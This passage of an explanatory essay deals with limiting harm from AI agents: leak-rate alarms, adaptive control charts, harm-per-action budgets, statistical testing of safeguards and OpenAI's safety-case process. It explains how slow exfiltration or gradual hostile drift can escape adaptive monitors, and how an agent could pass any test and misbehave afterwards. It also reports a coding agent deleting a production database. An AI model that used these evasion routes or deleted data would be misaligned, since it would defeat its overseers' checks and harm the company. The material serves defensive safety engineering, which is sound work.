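A thief could use only part of the permitted rate, which makes the leak harder to detect but also slower. Suppose a company's outgoing traffic averages 500 kilobytes per second, and its hourly averages are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 kilobytes per second. A CUSUM test checks these averages and raises one false alarm a year. The delay formulas that Ramtin and colleagues proved then give roughly these losses for a one-terabyte model.

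| Extra traffic (kilobytes per second) | Average time to the alarm | Loss before the alarm | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 hours | 5 GB | 0.5% |
| 10 | 24 days | 21 GB | 2.1% |
| 3.5 | 86 days | 26 GB | 2.6% |
| 1 | 212 days | 18 GB | 1.8% |

The average loss peaks at about 26 gigabytes, because a faster leak triggers the alarm sooner and a slower one carries too little data. Without the cap, a thief might copy the whole file before any alarm could help. A real monitor would do somewhat worse than the table shows, since the test performs this well only when the size of the leak is known in advance. The table also assumes that normal traffic never changes.

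### Alarms that adapt

A growing company sends out more data every year, so its operators will probably let the alarm's baseline adjust as traffic grows. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, study the risk of this adjustment. A control chart raises an alarm when a measured quantity leaves a band around its average. The designer can fix the band after an initial period or keep recalculating it from recent data.

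Helm and colleagues simulated five agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, answering 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning from one another. Helm and colleagues reduced the state of the whole group to one number per step and charted it. Ordinary learning set off repeated false alarms when the chart's normal range was fixed, but these mostly stopped when the range was based on the latest 200 steps.

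One agent was then made to give a meaningless stock answer up to 75% of the time. The adaptive chart clearly detected this change when it happened over 10 steps, but mostly missed it when it happened over 800, because the band moved along with it. With the gradual change, the other agents' accuracy declined slowly and ended up lower than after the sudden one.

Helm and colleagues also prove that, for adaptive charts of this type, enough hostile agents can slowly shift the group's behaviour by any amount below a certain ceiling while the chance of an alarm stays close to the ordinary false-alarm rate. CUSUM has the same weakness if it takes its baseline from recent data. Helm and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every slow attacker.

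The proof assumes that normal observations are independent and follow the same distribution, which Helm and colleagues admit isn't true even in their own simulation. It also assumes how hostile answers affect the chart. The result is therefore better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often deployed monitors would fail.

The company's 26-gigabyte figure therefore holds only while the baseline stays fixed. If the baseline follows recent traffic, a slow enough leak can come to count as normal. Checking each action separately doesn't solve this either. Fokou's design deliberately judges every action on its own and leaves harm from many individually legitimate actions to rate limits and quotas.

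A cap on the total data uploaded doesn't have this weakness, because slow uploads still count toward it. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes such a cap for the servers that run a model. It argues that a developer's best model may generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters. Suppose both numbers are one trillion and the weights take up one terabyte. At 10 bits per token, the model's total output is 1.25 terabytes, so a cap high enough to allow all of it would also allow the weights to be stolen.

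The post suggests compressing the output with a weaker model that the developer could accept losing. The servers then send only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions. In the optimistic case this takes 0.1 bits per token, or 12.5 gigabytes in total, which is 1.25% of the weights. The cap would also have to count hidden channels, such as the timing of messages. The post's author, who isn't a security expert, gives the proposal about a 25% chance of being a relatively cheap way to stop attackers who can't physically enter the data centre, and about a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

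### Harm per action and detection delay

These examples suggest a condition that any design relying on an alarm should meet:

harm per action × number of actions before the agent is stopped < tolerable loss.

The number of actions includes the time needed to respond, and it should be close to the worst case, not the average.

Suppose the $5 million database holds a million customer records worth $5 each, and the company can bear a loss of $5,000, or 1,000 records. If the agent takes ten actions before the monitor detects misbehaviour and another 70 before the operator responds, each action may delete at most 12 records. If the monitor stops the agent automatically, the limit rises to just under 100. A faster response therefore lets the company set a higher limit.

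With the suspicion scores from the earlier example, a monitor could still miss a ten-action deadline up to 6% of the time. No statistical test of this kind has a maximum delay, so the company has to choose a delay that the monitor will exceed only very rarely. The company could also add a counter that blocks all deletions after 1,000 records until a person resets it. This limit doesn't depend on detecting misbehavior. But if the counter resets automatically every day, the agent could delete the whole database in less than three years.

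Multiplying the largest possible harm by the longest possible delay can be far too pessimistic, because one kind of misbehaviour rarely has both. A leak of one megabyte per second would total more than seven terabytes over 86 days, but it would set off the alarm within hours. If a company has a fixed baseline and its design fails the simple check, it can calculate the loss for each rate separately, as in the table.

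Such limits also slow down useful work. Without a limit, the agent could remove 200,000 obsolete records with one command. At 12 records per action, the job would take nearly 17,000 actions, or more than a day and a half. The company could let a person approve a higher limit for such a job, though this would bring back some of the work of reviewing requests.

### Harm that can't be divided

An agent can still do some kinds of harm in one action, however low the limit on its data transfer rate. A password or encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, so it would leak in about half a minute even at one byte per second, and a cap that low would make the agent useless. The limit protects customer data only slightly better. At one megabyte per second, a million one-kilobyte records would leak in under 17 minutes, and leaking even one record may do serious harm.

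An AI company's research ideas are also hard to protect in this way. RAND points out in a later report that they can leak through conversations or a visible screen, whereas a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember.

Sometimes the company can limit the damage a single action does. A stolen password is useless once somebody has changed it, and a token that expires after ten minutes gives a thief little time to use it. An email to a million customers can go out in batches, so that the company can stop the rest if early recipients complain. But nobody can change a customer's medical history after an agent has published it, so the company has to keep such information out of the agent's reach or review every message that could carry it outside.

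## Testing the safeguards and stating what has been shown

Suppose the company has put the dangerous commands behind a gate, narrowed the agent's permissions and arranged separate backups. A customer may still ask how the company knows that these safeguards work. Months of running without an accident are weak evidence that they would prevent a rare catastrophe.

### What a clean record rules out

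If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about

p = 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than this, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. A thousand clean trials therefore rule out failure rates above 0.3%. But with 100 dangerous actions a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would give the company a 26% chance of catastrophe every day.

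Suppose the company tolerates a 1% chance of losing the database in a year. The agent takes 36,500 dangerous actions a year, so each can have at most a 1 in 3.65 million chance of failing. Showing this takes about 11 million trials without a failure, which is 300 years of normal operation. One year without a failure can't rule out a 95% chance of catastrophe in the next. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 17 million.

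A vendor with 300 similar customers could collect 11 million trials in a year. Pooling those trials would work if the deployments were really alike and every customer reported its accidents. But the deletion at PocketOS depended on an access token in an unrelated file, and details like that differ between customers. Strictly speaking, a new version of the agent also restarts the count, because the old trials tested a different system.

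Large samples are necessary even when the event is common. Singh considers simulated robots that plan to come too close to each other in about 45% of episodes. A test that reliably passes a system at 45% and almost never passes one at 46% needs about 22,942 trials on average, while the evaluation he studied had 40. His formula divides the evidence required by the evidence per trial:

trials ≥ d(0.95‖0.00625) / D(45%‖46%) ≈ 4.62 nats / 0.0002 nats.

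The 0.95 is the chance of passing a system at 45%, and the 0.00625 is the permitted chance of passing one at 46%. The same division gives the figure for the coding agent. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 3 nats of evidence against a failure rate of one in 3.65 million, and each clean trial yields only about 0.00000027 nats, so the test needs about 11 million clean trials.

Singh also points out that correlated actions don't count as independent trials. If the agent deletes 50 test volumes in one cleanup job, the company has probably learned little more than it would have from one deletion. A test that crashes before anyone can tell whether the agent would have failed provides no observation, so the company shouldn't record it as clean.

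### Testing the gate instead of the agent

The company can learn much more per trial by assuming that the agent will try to delete the database and testing only whether the gate stops it. If the gate blocks all 300 staged attempts, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the agent loses access after its first blocked attempt, the same 1% limit applies to the chance that it ever gets through, however often it would have tried. If people restore access twice after real attempts, the limit rises to about 3%.

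As long as the staged attempts resemble real ones, 300 trials can support a claim that would otherwise need 11 million. Claude Code's auto mode failed mostly where the user's permission was ambiguous, so a test of only blatant deletions would overstate the safeguard's reliability.

Singh notes that dividing a fixed number of trials among more conditions leaves fewer for each. If the 300 attempts are split equally among ten kinds of command, 30 clean attempts for each kind show only that its miss rate is below about 10%. Each of these limits has to rise to about 16% to give 95% confidence that all ten hold together.

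### Estimating failures too rare to count

Some researchers try to estimate how often a model fails without waiting for it to fail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the problem that a sample of n outputs can't distinguish between failure probabilities far below 1/n, because it almost always contains no failures.

One of their approaches is importance sampling, which makes the dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects the result for that change. Suppose somebody marks the live volume as obsolete in one session in 100,000, and the agent then deletes it 10% of the time. A tester who stages 1,000 such sessions will see about 100 deletions. Dividing the 10% rate by 100,000 gives one deletion per million sessions, a rate that would have taken millions of ordinary sessions to measure. But the estimate includes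 only the routes to deletion that the tester found, and the tester has to know how often each one arises.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the numbers inside the model just before it chooses an output, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. In one version, the program splits each set of numbers into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different samples, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

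Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and extrapolation on three very small language models, with eight kinds of random input. They estimated how often a model would pick a particular next token when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. Importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain counting.

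Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a measure that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The penalty is 6.7 points for guessing a tenth of the true probability and 1.4 points for guessing ten times the true probability. Many of the methods often returned an estimate of zero, for which the score is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using the known true probabilities.

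Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those true probabilities in a real deployment. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and a new estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new estimator beat the best earlier extrapolation method on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, an error that a company worried about its database would probably prefer.

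In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five much larger language models. They altered each model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results to correct for the change. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer that rare.

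A single answer to each request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each request was repeated 10,000 times. Harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

One in 10,000 is still 365 times the failure rate that the company can tolerate. Extrapolation reaches much lower probabilities, but only in tests on tiny models with artificial inputs. The estimates are also hard to check. Wu and Hilton needed about four billion samples per model and input type to find the true probabilities, and the company would need its millions of trials to check an estimate for its agent. So it seems sensible to treat a high estimate as a good reason to stop and a low one as weak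 reassurance.

### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of whom worked at Anthropic, forecast what will happen over many thousands of requests from a test of a few hundred. For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model responds in the unwanted way. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

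and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst request in a much larger set.

Suppose the agent has at least a one in a million chance of deleting the database in each of the riskiest 1% of test situations, and at least a one in 100,000 chance in each of the riskiest 0.1%. If p is this minimum probability, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by five-sixths. The forecast is then about one in 15,000 for the worst of 10,000 situations and one in 3,000 for the worst of 100,000.

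In their main test, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely Claude models were to give instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Its average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests some forecasts were wrong by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

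Even a tenfold error could mean that the company's forecast yearly risk of 1% is really 10%. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. Tests in which no file contained a stray access token wouldn't have predicted the PocketOS deletion. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular text, which takes a single pass through the model. For an agent that reasons before acting, measuring the probability of a command would usually require repeated sampling.

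### After the test ends

Evidence from a test period does not bind a system that may behave differently afterwards. Singh gives a formal condition under which this is a strict limit on any test:

- Until the system passes, everything the evaluator observes has exactly the same joint distribution as it would without an attacker.
- The attacker can tell that the system has passed before acting again, and nobody can withdraw the pass.
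- The attacker keeps its access afterwards, while nobody inspects what the system does.

The expected number of extra harmful events over the next H actions can then be as high as

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ),

or higher. Here v is the rate of harmful events under attack, p is the ordinary rate, and 1 − γ is the lowest acceptable chance that a sound system passes. If v is one in 1,000, p is close to zero and sound systems pass at least 95% of the time, the company could expect about 35 extra deletions over a year's 36,500 dangerous actions. The first would be enough.

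The proof is that the attacked system and the sound one produce statistically identical records until the system passes, so any test passes both equally often. A longer or cleverer test doesn't help, even with 11 million clean trials. A pass can still be correct about the test period. Singh's attacker may also be an outsider who tampers with the agent's inputs, so the agent needn't be deceptive.

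Safeguards that stay in place after the test can make the last part of the condition false. A gate continues to inspect every command, and an agent without permission to delete the database still can't delete it. Singh's live monitor also keeps running, although it reacts only after harmful events. If the gate is an AI model, the company has to consider whether the gate's behaviour could change too.

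### A weak claim and a usable one

Suppose the company tells its customers that undetected damage is bounded. This is true because the agent can't destroy more than the $5 million database. It would still be true if an alarm sounded one second after the agent deleted everything, because the damage would have been detected.

A more useful claim might read:

> The agent can delete the production database only through the cloud provider's API, and a gate checks every such call. The gate blocked all 300 deletions the company staged, so with 95% confidence it misses fewer than 1% of attempts like these. The first block ends the agent's access until a person restores it. If a deletion gets through, the company loses at most $2,500 of data and four hours of service, because it makes a separate backup every six hours. An operator answers alarms within ten minutes. The agent can take about 70 actions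 in that time, and none of them can delete the backup. The claim holds only if the gate covers every route to deletion, real attempts resemble the staged ones, and the backup can be restored. It does not cover the disclosure of customer records.

This statement lists the actions covered, the largest single loss, the miss rate, the response time and the assumptions. A reader can dispute each part separately, and more easily if the company also gives its basis for each one.

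| Part of the claim | What it rests on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 300 blocks out of 300 limit the miss rate to 1% | A theorem | The attempts were not independent |
| The gate blocked every staged deletion | A measured error rate | Real attempts look different |
| An operator answers within ten minutes | Measured response times | The alarm sounds on a Friday night |
| A deletion loses at most six hours of data | An engineering limit | The agent obtains a credential for the backup |

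A theorem's conclusion is certain only if its assumptions hold, and someone has to establish those by measurement or engineering. If the company relied on a KL bound instead, the stealth limit would be one of these assumptions, and it would be hard to check by observation.

The engineering limit is often the easiest part of the claim to verify. An engineer can try to delete the backup with the agent's credentials and see whether the provider refuses. The limit also makes the claim less sensitive to errors in its other parts. If the true miss rate is 10% instead of 1%, one attempt on an unprotected database has an expected cost of $500,000. With the separate backup, the expected cost of lost data is $250, plus a one-in-ten chance of the outage.

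A stated response time should cover everything between the first sign of trouble and the stop. For example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, its teams are then expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The coding agent would take about 420 actions in that hour, about four of them dangerous.

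### What OpenAI asks of a safety case

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives guidelines for making such arguments about its own training runs. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration because each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

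The documentation should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI wants developers to clean up training tasks that reward cheating and to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run, to find gaps. They should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, which would address the worry that an agent could edit its own log.

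*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of the review process. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, the developer should immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should publish its findings.

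Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. This is a good safeguard because an agent that triggers an alert on a Friday evening can no longer keep running unattended all weekend. But the pause comes after the action that triggered the alert, so the safety case has to rely on containment for harm done in a single step. The two press accounts mention monitoring that should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, but they don't give a maximum miss rate or the largest tolerable loss, both of which a reader would need to judge a finished safety case.

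The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company, so they wouldn't apply to the coding agent at work. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the measures would be enough, but thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to the public.

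OpenAI also signed agreements that month with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
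2. Strong tests do not elicit such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The first three concern training, tests and past use, so they can't by themselves guarantee what a model will do next, even if Apollo confirms them. The fourth is more useful for a deployed agent, provided a monitor reads the reasoning and can stop the agent before it acts.
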